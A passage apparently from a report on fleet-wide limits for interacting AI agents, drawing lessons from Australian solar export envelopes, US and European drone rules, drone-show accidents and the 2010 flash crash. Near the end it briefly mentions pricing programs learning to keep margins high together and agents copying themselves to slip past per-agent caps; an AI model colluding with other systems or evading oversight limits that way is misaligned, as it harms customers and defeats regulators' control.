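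Real networks behave this way because low-voltage lines carry power on three coupled phases, and a load on one phase can support the voltage on another. *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems* (De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Belgian street with 15 homes. The conventional method, which checks the network only at full use, let the homes import 54.0 kilowatts in total and export 111.2. When the homes on one phase drew none of their allowance, 12 voltages fell below the legal minimum. A stricter method, which also checks combinations in which whole phases are idle, produced no violations in the tested cases but cut total imports to 31.1 kilowatts and total exports to 56.2. De Carvalho and colleagues concede that extreme cases outside the seven combinations they check might still cause problems.

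AI agents can offset one another in a similar way. Suppose that coding agents may submit 100 changes an hour because reviewing agents can check 100 an hour. That limit is safe while the reviewers work at full speed, but not if they stop. If some agents in a fleet absorb what others produce, the check has to include the combinations in which the absorbing agents are idle.

An organisation that controls every agent need not keep them within the rectangle. Liu and Braslavsky point out that one company managing all the households on a network can steer them anywhere within *F*, whereas several companies would need costly coordination to do the same. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) combines the two approaches, setting a joint limit for customers who coordinate and separate limits for the rest.

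### Illustration: a shared capacity

The numbers in this calculation and the next two are invented. Suppose 1,000 agents use the service that can handle 6,000 requests a minute. If each agent may send at most 6 requests a minute, the total cannot exceed 6,000. But if each agent sends at that rate 15 per cent of the time and is otherwise idle, the fleet averages 900 requests a minute, and 85 per cent of the capacity goes unused.

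With a cap of 20, the service receives 3,000 requests in an average minute and fails only when more than 300 agents run at the cap at once. If agents become active independently, the number active averages 150, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11. More than 300 active agents would be over 13 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of that in any given minute is below 1 in 10³⁰. But if a single event such as a news alert activates all the agents, 20,000 requests arrive and the service fails.

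The risk therefore depends almost entirely on how often such events occur. If one comes every week, the service fails every week, even though failure would be very unlikely if the agents acted independently. A milder event that only doubles each agent's chance of being active, to 30 per cent, raises the average number of active agents to 300, and the service fails in about half of the affected minutes.

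Even the cap of 6 rests on the assumptions that there are never more than 1,000 agents, that every request takes the same effort, that the capacity stays at 6,000, and that requests arrive evenly within the minute. The cap also has to count retries, because an agent that gets no answer may ask again just when the service is overloaded. A limit per agent protects a shared capacity only if someone also limits the number of agents or lowers each agent's share as more join.

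### Illustration: a shared cause

Suppose that each agent has a probability of 0.001 of failing in any hour, and that 5 per cent of that probability comes from a cause that makes every agent fail at once, such as a fault in a model they all use. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 an hour, so the whole fleet fails about once every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years.

If all failures were independent, ten agents would fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻³⁰. The shared cause raises that probability to about 0.00005, whether the fleet has ten agents or ten thousand. Adding spare agents of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does reducing the failures that are specific to one agent. Halving the probability of a shared-cause failure would double the average time between fleet failures to 40,000 hours.

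The danger is also hard to see in ordinary records. A fleet of 1,000 agents averages about one failure an hour, with or without the shared cause. The owner can estimate that rate within days, because each hour of operation provides 1,000 agent-hours of evidence. Total failures are harder to detect because the same hour provides only one hour of evidence about the fleet as a whole. A fleet with this flaw has roughly a 65 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a total failure.

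The model assumes that the shared cause is equally likely at every hour and always affects every agent. In practice, updates concentrate the risk in the hours after a release, and some faults affect only the agents that use a particular tool. The weakest assumption is the 5 per cent figure, since tests of one agent cannot measure it.

An owner who doesn't know the shared fraction can still limit the damage. If the work can continue after the fleet suddenly loses 200 agents, then no model version, supplier or data feed should serve more than 200. This limit protects the fleet only if the groups it creates have different faults. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often give the same wrong answer, which is a reason not to count two brands of model as two independent groups.

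### Illustration: feedback

In the third case, each agent adds 0.002 of the last disturbance, so the multiplier *g* of the feedback loop is 0.002*N*. With 400 agents, *g* is 0.8, and about 11 per cent of the disturbance remains after ten steps. With 600, *g* is 1.2, and the disturbance grows sixfold over the same period. The limit is 500 agents, where *g* equals 1.

Because the total movement grows steeply as *g* nears 1, a ceiling well below 1 is safer. A ceiling of 0.5 would allow 250 agents.

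Such a ceiling also allows for errors in measuring the agents' reactions. If each agent actually adds 0.0024 instead of 0.002, the limit falls from 500 agents to 416. A fleet of 400 is still just inside the limit, but it magnifies a disturbance 25 times in total instead of the five times its owner expected.

This model assumes that all agents see the same signal, react at the same moment and respond in proportion to its size. It can fail when there are delays, since agents may correct a disturbance that others have already corrected. It also fails when agents react only to large movements, and these agents will look stable in every mild test.

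A limit on an individual agent can cap how strongly that agent reacts, but someone who can count the agents in the fleet has to decide whether another may join.

### Four ways to divide a limit

Fixed shares are the simplest way to divide a fleet limit. The operator of the shared resource can instead recalculate the shares as conditions change, let agents reserve capacity in advance, or charge a price that rises with congestion.

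| Method | Safety | Waste | Fairness | Dependence on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Sound in every combination while capacity and the number of agents stay the same | High, because idle agents keep their shares | Easy to check, with equal or agreed shares | None after setup |
| Recalculated shares | Sound if the estimates are right and old shares expire | Low to moderate | Depends on the formula | Regular, with a safe fallback when the link fails |
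| Reservations | Sound if the operator refuses excess bookings and blocks use without a booking | Moderate, from bookings that nobody uses | Favours whoever books first, unless the operator rations bookings | Before each use |
| Congestion prices | No guarantee, because agents may pay and continue | Low if the operator can predict how agents respond | Favours whoever can pay | Regular |

Recalculation could recover much of the unused capacity in the first illustration. In a minute when 150 agents are active, the operator could leave each idle agent 1 request and give each active one 34, for a total of 5,950 requests. If the operator raises one agent's share before another agent has accepted the offsetting cut, the fleet's combined shares can exceed its capacity. An agent that has lost its connection may still be using its old share, so the operator must count that share as taken until it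 expires.

With reservations, agents communicate before they act, so a link failure after booking does little harm. But agents book more than they need, as when AI assistants hold tables at several restaurants for one meal. A charge for unused bookings would discourage this. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes something close to a reservation scheme for electricity, in which households request the envelope they intend to use.

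Prices direct capacity to the tasks whose owners value it most, but they give the weakest protection. An owner with plenty of money may ignore them, and agents that all respond to one price can increase or cut their use at the same time. Prices are therefore better used inside a hard limit. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) describes such a combination in South Australia. Electricity retailers rewarded customers who let them reduce solar output when wholesale prices were negative, and the retailers' control systems had to work with the network's own dynamic limits.

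### Household solar in Australia

Australian households provide the best test so far of recalculated shares. Solar panels in one neighbourhood all reach full output around midday, but the local network's designers relied on customers behaving differently from one another. Grid companies first responded with fixed export limits, which CSIRO calls "inherently conservative by design".

In South Australia, the usual limit on solar exports was 5 kilowatts per phase. SA Power Networks, the state's local grid operator, calculated that in the long run its existing equipment could accept only 1.5 kilowatts per customer under fixed limits. Its *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports on a trial of variable limits, which the company ran with AusNet, a grid company in Victoria. From September 2021, new solar customers in congested parts of South Australia could choose between a fixed limit of 1.5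 kilowatts per phase and one that varied between 1.5 and 10.

Every 15 minutes, software estimates how much more power the area below each of about 75,000 transformers can export. It uses weather data to estimate the consumption and solar output of each property, adds these up for each transformer, and compares the result with the area's capacity. It then divides the remaining capacity equally among the customers with flexible limits. A home with 6 kilowatts of panels gets no more than 6, and the software redistributes any excess in further rounds. The company has few measurements from its low-voltage lines, so it modelled typical networks and assigned each transformer the capacity of the type its network most resembles.

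The limits travel over the internet to the inverter, to a small device beside it, or to the manufacturer's cloud service, which passes them on. All three routes start with a common protocol, CSIP-AUS. According to Ausgrid's *NSW ACT Utility interconnection handbook*, the protocol became part of an Australian technical specification in July 2025 and also carries emergency orders to reduce solar output. When the power link to Victoria failed in November 2022, SA Power Networks used its own emergency control to set the flexible customers' export limits to zero on three days, and their output fell as intended.

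When the connection fails, the inverter falls back to 1.5 kilowatts, the fixed share that the network can accept from every home at once. The fallback is therefore safe even if every home loses its connection at the same time. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports offered to all customers in South Australia* sets the fallback at zero instead on single-wire rural lines, and its *Solar Flexible Exports* sets the minimum limit at zero for a few other properties where the network has very little spare capacity. In the illustration with 1,000 agents, the equivalent fallback is 6 requests a minute.

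A fault during the trial showed that a single error can send many sites to their safe fallback at once. On 23 December, one wrong weather reading stopped the software that calculates the limits. The inverters had limits for up to an hour ahead, and when these ran out, all sites without a manual setting fell back to 1.5 kilowatts together. This did no harm because the trial fleet was small, but if 100,000 homes each cut their exports from 5 kilowatts to 1.5 at the same moment, the grid would lose 350 megawatts.

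SA Power Networks responded by fixing the fault and extending the time before the fallback applies from 30 minutes to four hours. The longer wait makes a mass fallback less likely, but it also lets inverters act on older information. Changing output gradually reduces the shock in either case. The technical specification now includes new tests for loss of communication and for how fast output changes, according to the Australian National University (ANU, 2025).

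### What the trial measured

On average, the South Australian customers could export 10 kilowatts, or as much as their equipment allowed, 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 98 per cent the company had predicted. More than 99.5 per cent of voltage readings were within the acceptable range. Outside the week of the link failure, only 20 readings were too high while no export limit was in force.

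These figures come from a period when few homes shared the spare capacity. During the trial, 36 per cent of eligible customers chose the flexible limit, compared with more than 85 per cent in the later rollout. SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* reports that by the end of 2025 the offer covered new and upgrading solar customers throughout the state. As more homes share the capacity, limits below the maximum should become more common.

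AusNet's participants were in areas where capacity was already short, and most had previously not been allowed to export any power. Their limit was below their inverter's capacity about 75 per cent of the time, but they could still export about 3 kilowatts on average. AusNet recalculated the limits weekly from past meter readings, and it warns that a sudden change in customers' behaviour could affect the network before the limits are updated. That delay would be a serious weakness for AI agents, whose behaviour can change overnight with an update.

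South Australian inverters kept to their limits in more than 99.97 per cent of five-minute intervals. This result also needs caution because it relies on the devices' own reports, and devices could communicate for only 89.3 per cent of daylight hours. Weak sun in the early morning and late afternoon explains part of that gap. In AusNet's trial, one faulty installation raised the share of intervals with a breach from 0.04 to 1.43 per cent. A fleet average would not have shown whether many homes were slightly over their limits or one was far over.

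Enforcement at scale turned out to be harder than the trial suggested. The South Australian Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023) explains that state rules require owners to keep their systems connected. If they ignore warnings, their export limit stays at 1.5 kilowatts, which gives them a reason to repair the link. Even so, SA Power Networks' *Get your 2025 Flexible Exports compliance off to a good start* reported that about a quarter of flexible sites were not compliant. SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* reports that the company has raised compliance among all small generators from about 40 per cent to 90 per cent since 2022 by pursuing unfinished registrations and missing tests. An operator of AI agents should expect similar work, because an agent that never registered will not receive its limit.

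### The price of equal shares

SA Power Networks chose equal shares partly because a small majority of the people consulted in a national working group preferred them. Equal shares are easy to explain, but they can leave much of the network's capacity unused, because the home in the worst position determines what everyone gets.

In *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations*, Rhodes and Mathieu (2026) measured how much fairer limits reduce total solar exports on a simulated network with 56 connection points. When they maximised total exports, the network could accept 22.43 units, but most points far from the substation got nothing. Equal limits reduced the total to 11.82. Guaranteeing every point that equal share and then distributing the remaining capacity raised the total only to 12.56. Proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms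 of the shares, reached 15.68. The logarithm gives an extra unit more weight when it goes to a customer with a small share than to one with a large share, so no customer is left with zero.

The loss from dividing limits fairly varies with the network and the definition of fairness. In *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, the strictest setting reduced the average range by only about 14 per cent compared with a looser one. An operator can also cap the loss in advance. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) limits how much more solar power a fair division may waste than the most efficient one.

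Rhodes and Mathieu suggest sharing money instead of capacity. A company that manages all the households could divide capacity in the most productive way, pay each household what it would have earned under equal limits, and then distribute the surplus. This works for people who install panels as an investment, but less well for those who need the service itself. They warn that a household could lose its air conditioning for a time. Similarly, the owner of an AI shopping agent might accept payment for waiting, but a patient whose agent cannot reach the hospital's booking system still needs an appointment.

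### Capping numbers and controlling updates

Hammond and colleagues suggest that, for the most important AI systems that adapt to one another, regulators may need to limit the number of interacting agents, control whether models update at the same time, and restrict the size and frequency of learning updates. They do not test these measures.

A cap on the number of agents directly limits feedback, and it protects a shared capacity if each agent also has a limit. Drone rules use such caps. A cap does little about a shared cause of failure, which can disable 50 identical agents as easily as 5,000. Software agents are also harder to count because, as Hammond and colleagues note, they are easy to duplicate. An owner with permission for one agent could have it start ten helpers, or could keep the count at one and have it work ten times as fast. A cap on total requests or on the combined reaction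 *g* is therefore harder to evade than a cap on the number of agents. Hammond and colleagues also mention congestion pricing to hold numbers down, but a price alone cannot guarantee that the fleet stays below 500.

Staggered updates address the shared cause. If an owner with 1,000 agents updates 100 of them each day, a fault that appears within a day reaches 100 agents instead of all of them. But a fault that only a rare input triggers will have spread to the whole fleet before anyone notices. Staggering also delays urgent security repairs and makes different versions work side by side, which can cause trouble, as it did for the simulated drivers who had learned to pull over to opposite sides of the road. Hammond and colleagues therefore leave open whether a rule should separate updates or synchronise them. Agents that must follow a common convention should change it together. For most other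 changes, updating agents in separate groups is safer. Many owners rent their model from a developer, so they can stagger updates only if the developer keeps the old version available.

A limit on the size of updates is the hardest of the three to write. A small change to a model can produce a large change in behaviour, so the limit has to cap how far measured behaviour departs from that of the version the regulator approved. In the feedback illustration, *g* is 0.9 for 450 agents. If each update strengthens the agents' reactions by 1 per cent, every update looks harmless compared with the previous one, but the eleventh takes *g* above 1. Limiting how often agents may update helps only if the overseer uses the time between updates to measure *g* again.

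### What safety margins cost

Operators often keep a safety margin by using less than the full capacity. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes* includes this margin by multiplying the total that the network could accept by a factor β, between 0 and 1. With β at 0.8, the service in the first illustration would plan for 4,800 requests instead of 6,000, and a fixed cap per agent would drop from 6 to 4.8.

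A percentage margin works well for measurement errors, such as a capacity that turns out to be 10 per cent lower than expected, but poorly when agents act together. With a cap of 20, a shared trigger produces 20,000 requests, and the service fails whether the operator planned for 6,000 or 4,800. To survive this with a margin alone, the operator has to return to the cap of 6 and leave most of the capacity unused on ordinary days.

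Separating the agents' triggers can allow a higher cap on each agent. Suppose the operator can ensure that no single event activates more than 500 of the 1,000 agents, while the rest are still independently active 15 per cent of the time. About 575 agents are then active during such an event. A cap of 9 allows 666 agents to run at the cap at once, which leaves room for even a very unlikely surge among the other agents. Each agent can make 50 per cent more requests than under the cap of 6. The higher cap relies on the evidence that the triggers are separate. If that evidence is wrong and all 1,000 agents respond to one event, 9,000 requests arrive and the service fails.

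Margins also need revision when the fleet changes. Hill (2026), in *Export limits eased for big rooftop PV systems*, reports that strict limits on solar exports to Australia's biggest isolated grid have eased as batteries smooth the midday surplus. The change also encourages exports during the evening peak, when the grid needs the power.

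## How drone rules limit numbers, density and separation

Drone regulators already cap the number of aircraft and restrict where they may fly, and newer schemes also require operators to reserve airspace before take-off. The caps usually apply to one pilot or one company. The reservations come closer to a fleet envelope because they cover all drone operators sharing the same airspace.

### One pilot, several aircraft

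Section 107.35 of Part 107, the US rules for small commercial drones, forbids anyone to pilot more than one aircraft at a time. The ban also applies to visual observers, who watch the sky for other aircraft. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* quotes Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that automation does not lift the ban.

Operators can apply for a waiver. The FAA has allowed four aircraft per pilot for customers of Skydio, a US drone maker, and six for Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones. The FAA's sample application, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*, is for four octocopters of the same make and model.

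These limits keep the drones from needing more attention than one pilot can give. If each drone needs a human's help 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then with four drones, two or more need help at once about 0.23 per cent of the time. With six drones, the figure is 0.57 per cent, so going from four to six more than doubles the time when one pilot is not enough. The calculation does not hold if a gust of wind or a software fault affects all the drones together, which is more likely when they are the same model.

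A per-pilot limit does not account for other operators nearby. If 25 pilots with waivers for four aircraft each fly all of them over the same district, 100 drones are in the air and every pilot complies. The waiver is a kind of agent limit, but the unit to inspect is a pilot with a small group of drones.

### Permits, certificates and caps in the Part 108 proposal

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025).

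The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet final, so its numbers may differ from the proposed ones. On 10 July 2026 it went to the White House office that reviews regulations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the 7 December deadline set by Congress, and the review was still under way the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

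An operator would need either a permit, for lower-risk work, or a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the limits for permits. These are some of them:

| Type of work | Maximum weight of each drone | Maximum active drones | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
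| Civic work under a government contract | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 pounds | 50 | 2 |
| Flight testing | 1,320 pounds | No limit | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 pounds | 1 | 3 |

Supply Chain Dive gives the same figures for package delivery. Farm drones may weigh up to 1,320 pounds, but a permit allows them to fly only over the least populated land and in smaller fleets than delivery drones.

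A delivery company that wants more than 100 active drones needs a certificate. It must then set up a safety management system, adopt a training programme that the FAA accepts, and pass validation tests. Companies can therefore exceed the cap of 100, but only under closer scrutiny.

The threshold applies to each company separately. Two companies with 100 drones each can both fly on permits, while a single company with 101 cannot. Together, the two companies have 19,900 pairs of drones that might meet in the air, and 10,000 of those pairs consist of one drone from each company. Neither company's own procedures can keep such a pair apart unless the company knows where the other's drones will be. Five companies could have 500 drones over one town without exceeding any cap, because the proposal caps each operator's drones but not the total in the airspace.

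### Population density and aircraft density

The proposal's five categories group areas by how many people are on the ground, from remote areas in Category 1 to the centres of large cities in Category 5. The FAA would assign the categories using Oak Ridge National Laboratory's LandScan USA population dataset, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). An area falls into Category 5 if it is within half a mile of a LandScan cell with at least 2,500 people. Category 3 includes suburbs, and the FAA expects permit holders to make most of their deliveries to housing developments and single-family homes.

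The categories limit the harm that a falling drone can do, but they don't limit how crowded the air is. If drones fail independently and each flies the same number of hours, doubling the number of drones roughly doubles the number of mechanical failures. It also roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. A rule that treats 200 drones as twice the risk of 100 may therefore underestimate the risk of collision.

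Population also varies with the time of day and with events. A football ground may be nearly empty on a Tuesday and hold 40,000 people on a Saturday. An envelope that depends on exposure needs a population figure for the hour of the flight, or a separate rule for gatherings.

### Separation through shared flight plans

The proposal relies on shared flight plans to keep two particular drones apart, because limits on numbers and locations cannot do this. An operator describes a flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. If a block overlaps another flight's block in both space and time, the operator changes the route or the departure time before take-off. The industry calls this strategic deconfliction.

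Companies that provide the service would need certification under a companion rule, Part 146. An operator could hire one of these companies or act as its own provider (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*).

Some US operators already share plans through several competing providers. They use an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21, according to Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*. Under this standard, no central computer approves flights. A shared index records which providers hold plans for each area, and a provider adds a flight in four steps:

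1. It asks the index which other plans touch the area.
2. It fetches the details of those plans from the providers that hold them.
3. It checks its own flight for overlaps.
4. It submits the flight to the index, with proof that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby.

The proof prevents a race between providers. If another provider files a plan between the first provider's first and fourth steps, the proof is out of date, so the index refuses the first provider's submission and that provider has to check again. The imaginary banks had no such safeguard. Their agents all read an accurate count of 9,999 queued reports and each filed another, because nothing forced them to act one at a time.

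A plan protects others only while the drone follows it, so providers would also monitor conformance by comparing each drone's position with its plan. DroneLife notes that the proposal includes alerts to other operators when a drone behaves abnormally. The *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model*, which NASA hosts, puts conformance monitoring under tactical separation, which operates during flight, and deals with planning separately. Another report in NASA's archive, *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*, estimates the benefit of combining planning with monitoring. It simulates encounters between drones that keep to their plans and drones that have had to abandon theirs. That is the right case to study because two drones that both follow compatible plans should never meet.

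The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* already requires providers of conflict detection or conformance monitoring to submit a report from an approved test harness, which is software that runs the service through predefined cases. The FAA reviews aggregate data and does not expect detailed test results, so a reviewer may learn that a service passed but not how close it came to failing.

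Unmanned Airspace also raises the question of whether providers that are themselves drone operators will have the training and equipment to deal with air traffic controllers. A delivery company that runs its own planning service must answer requests from rivals, and it could delay their flights by answering slowly. Oversight under Part 146 would therefore have to cover response times as well as accuracy.

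### Aircraft outside the scheme

Crewed aircraft do not file plans with these services, and some do not broadcast their position at all. The proposal would give a Part 108 drone right of way over a crewed aircraft, with four exceptions that the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out. The drone must give way if the crewed aircraft

- broadcasts its position, through the standard system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
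- is in the busier controlled airspace around larger airports (Classes B and C);
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is over a Category 5 area.

In that controlled airspace and over Category 5 areas, the drone must also be able to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the issue for comment for 14 days. Many commenters wanted the FAA to require crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast their position, and some thought nothing else would work. A smaller group opposed the requirement and thought drone operators should bear more of the cost. Ryan reports that the aircraft owners' association AOPA wants drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because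 of the cost to pilots.

Other commenters objected that the technology for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position is too expensive and unproven. Even so, a pilot without a transmitter gains no protection from a plan she cannot see. The proposal requires detection where a collision would do the most harm and relies on broadcasting elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to limit the use of an expensive safeguard, but a collision over farmland can still kill the people in the aircraft.

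### Two delivery companies in one corridor

An invented example shows what shared plans add to caps. Companies A and B each hold a permit for 100 active drones. Their warehouses are on one side of a town and most of their customers are on the other. The only practical route between them is a 3-kilometre corridor with one lane in each direction. Drones fly at 20 metres a second and must stay 300 metres apart, so each lane can take one drone every 15 seconds, or 4 a minute.

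At dinner time, each company uses 60 drones on this route, 40 below its cap. A round trip takes 25 minutes, so each company sends 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 drones a minute into the outbound lane, well within the lane's capacity. Together they send 4.8 a minute, and a crossing takes 2.5 minutes. The lane therefore holds 4.8 × 2.5 = 12 drones on average, but only 10 can fit at the required distance apart.

Shared plans would reveal the problem before take-off, but they don't divide the lane well by themselves. Suppose A files first and spaces its drones 25 seconds apart. A drone from B needs 15 seconds clear in front and 15 behind, so it needs a 30-second gap. No gap is that long, so the planning service rejects every flight B proposes, although the lane is at only 60 per cent of capacity.

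If A instead sends a drone every 30 seconds, B can place one in the middle of each gap. Each company then sends 2 a minute and the lane is full. Each can have 50 drones on the route, fewer than the 60 it wanted and the 100 its permit allows. For this to work, A has to move flights it has already filed, and it has no reason to do so unless the companies have agreed on a rule for sharing the lane or an authority imposes one.

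In this example, the 300-metre spacing is the real limit on the fleet because it determines how many drones fit in the lane. If the companies halve it to 150 metres, the lane can take twice as many drones without a change to either company's permit. A regulator that approves plan-sharing without approving the spacing therefore lets others decide the density of traffic.

Flight plans that are compatible on the way out can still conflict when drones have to turn back. If a gust warning makes 50 drones turn back from the far side at the same moment, the return lane needs 12.5 minutes to take them all. Drones without enough battery to wait must land elsewhere, and the companies need to know that those sites have room for them.

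### Europe's risk assessments and traffic services

European rules handle operator approval separately from the traffic between operators. For many riskier flights, the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), whose current version is 2.5. The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below, and then the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. The two ratings together give one of six assurance levels, and a higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone's design, the crew's training and the operating procedures.

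The basic ground-risk rating does not take the number of drones into account. An operator has to address it elsewhere in the application, and the assessment covers only that operator's flights. Ten companies could each make a sound assessment for the same valley without anyone having assessed the valley as a whole.

U-space, a set of digital traffic services under a 2021 EU regulation, can fill that gap. In airspace that a member state designates for U-space, operators must have each flight authorised by a certified service provider, which checks the plan against other flights. Among flights of equal priority, the one filed first takes precedence, so company B's difficulty could also arise in Europe. Operators must also use services that identify drones, show restricted areas and report nearby traffic. Each member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring too.

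Before designating the airspace, the state assesses its risks and sets the operating conditions. These could include a limit on total traffic, because they apply to everyone who flies in the airspace. Outside designated airspace, there is no equivalent check between operators. The American proposal places the duties on the operator, so its protection would not depend on a government first designating an area.

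### A compact envelope for drone shows

A drone show is the simplest kind of fleet to write an operating envelope for, because its hundreds of aircraft are under one operator. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has no specific regulation for such shows, according to Transport Malta's *UAS Swarm Shows* (2024), so Transport Malta based its own conditions on British guidance. It treats a swarm as riskier than a single drone partly because a fault in one drone can affect the others.

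The conditions set no maximum number of drones, but the swarm may have no more than the show needs, and the operator must explain how the size of the crew increases with the number of drones. Transport Malta reasons that a larger swarm is more likely to hit somebody, although each drone hits no harder. A larger swarm also increases the chance of radio interference and of drones flying away.

Three nested volumes of air contain the swarm. The planned show stays inside the flight volume. A contingency volume around it gives a stray drone room to return, and an emergency buffer lies outside both. The buffer must be large enough to contain a drone that leaves the contingency volume in any direction and then loses all power and control. Its width must be at least the height of the two inner volumes together, so if they reach 120 metres, the buffer must be at least 120 metres wide. Spectators must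 stand beyond the buffer, so a separate minimum of 50 metres for the crowd line matters only for very low shows.

Other conditions deal with faults that could affect the whole swarm. The operator must identify every single point of failure, check for radio interference and use a function that automatically keeps the swarm inside its volume. A named person at the site must be able to abort the show, free from commercial pressure. The operator must also have a way to end the whole swarm's flight before it can leave the buffer.

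Transport Malta does not allow "return to home" as the fallback state for a drone swarm. A single drone that loses its radio link can often fly back to its starting point safely, but if 300 drones do so together, they cross one another's paths on the way to a small patch of ground. The fallback state has to be safe when the whole group enters it at once. The same was true of the German inverters that all switched off at one frequency.

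### The Orlando accident

On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described two errors before launch in its preliminary report. The show's layout was about seven degrees out of line with the drones' actual positions on the ground, and the final flight-path settings did not reach the drones.

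The errors brought the show closer to the audience, sent drones along the wrong paths and put the crowd-line geofence in the wrong place. A seven-degree rotation moves a drone that is 100 metres from the centre about 12 metres sideways. The preliminary report gives these facts but does not assign a probable cause.

Checking each drone's battery, motors and satellite reception would not have revealed either error. The operator could have caught the missing settings with a fleet-wide check that compared the flight path, alignment and geofence stored on every drone with the approved plan and blocked the launch if any differed. Catching the misalignment would also have required comparing the plan with the drones' measured positions on the ground.

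The geofence was supposed to protect the crowd if the flight paths were wrong, but it was misplaced too. A geofence positioned using the same data as the flight paths can fail along with them. Someone should measure the crowd line separately and check the geofence against that measurement. Malta requires applicants to explain how the navigational data matches the flight volume, and inspectors watch a demonstration flight. Both happen during the application, but the Orlando errors arose while the crew was setting up a particular show, so the geofence check has to be repeated before every launch.

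### What carries over to software agents

Of the drone rules, the limit on aircraft per pilot applies most directly to AI agents. A person who supervises several agents can also face two problems at once, so a company can measure how often its agents need help and how long each intervention takes. It should set the number of agents per supervisor using an hour of unusually high demand, such as the one after a model update, because average demand is a poor guide to an event that leaves every agent needing help.

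Caps on active aircraft carry over less well to software agents, which have no body and are easy to copy. The proposal would require each drone to carry lights and broadcast an identity, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. A cap on the number of agents would need an identity that copies cannot share.

Population categories suggest requiring more evidence where a failure would affect more people. A drone takes minutes to fly from a field to a city centre, and a geofence can stop it on the way, but a software agent can go from a test file to a hospital's patient records in one request. Each software resource should therefore be assigned a category, and the system that controls access should refuse any agent without approval for that category.

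Shared plans work when agents can get in each other's way at an identifiable place. A reservation can keep two coding agents from editing the same file at once, just as it can keep two drones out of the same block of air. In the earlier supplier portal example, the operator could have required each purchasing agent to declare its order before placing it. The operator would then have seen, before any order went through, that the seven manufacturers reacting to one forecast planned to order 14,000 bearings when only 12,000 were in stock.

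Other harms involve no location that could be reserved. Pricing programs can learn to keep margins high without conflicting over any resource, and two agents that combine harmless facts into a breach of privacy may never use the same file at the same time. Plans are also less reliable for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last. An overseer can measure a drone's departure from its route in metres, but it can only compare a software agent's actions with what the agent declared, such as the tools and records it expected to use and the amount it expected to spend.

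The dispute over aircraft that do not transmit also has a parallel on the open internet, where some agents will never declare themselves and nobody can make them. A portal can refuse entry to undeclared agents, much as a regulator can require transmitters in certain airspace. Where no one controls entry, each agent has to cope with others whose plans it cannot see, and a reservation system covers only the agents that choose to join.

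## How trading rules slow and halt interacting algorithms

Trading firms can't file their plans in advance as drone operators do, because a firm that announced a large sale would see the price fall before it had sold anything. Exchanges and regulators instead control trading algorithms by checking orders before they reach the market, limiting how fast orders arrive, and pausing trading when prices move too far. The American controls owe much to a 2010 crash that lasted about half an hour.

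### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within 36 minutes, with no news to explain it. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's central passage.

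The market was already uneasy on 6 May. *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) statement as a CFTC commissioner, mentions bad economic news from Europe and sellers who struggled to find buyers. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The staff report notes that the company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount using methods that took account of price and time.

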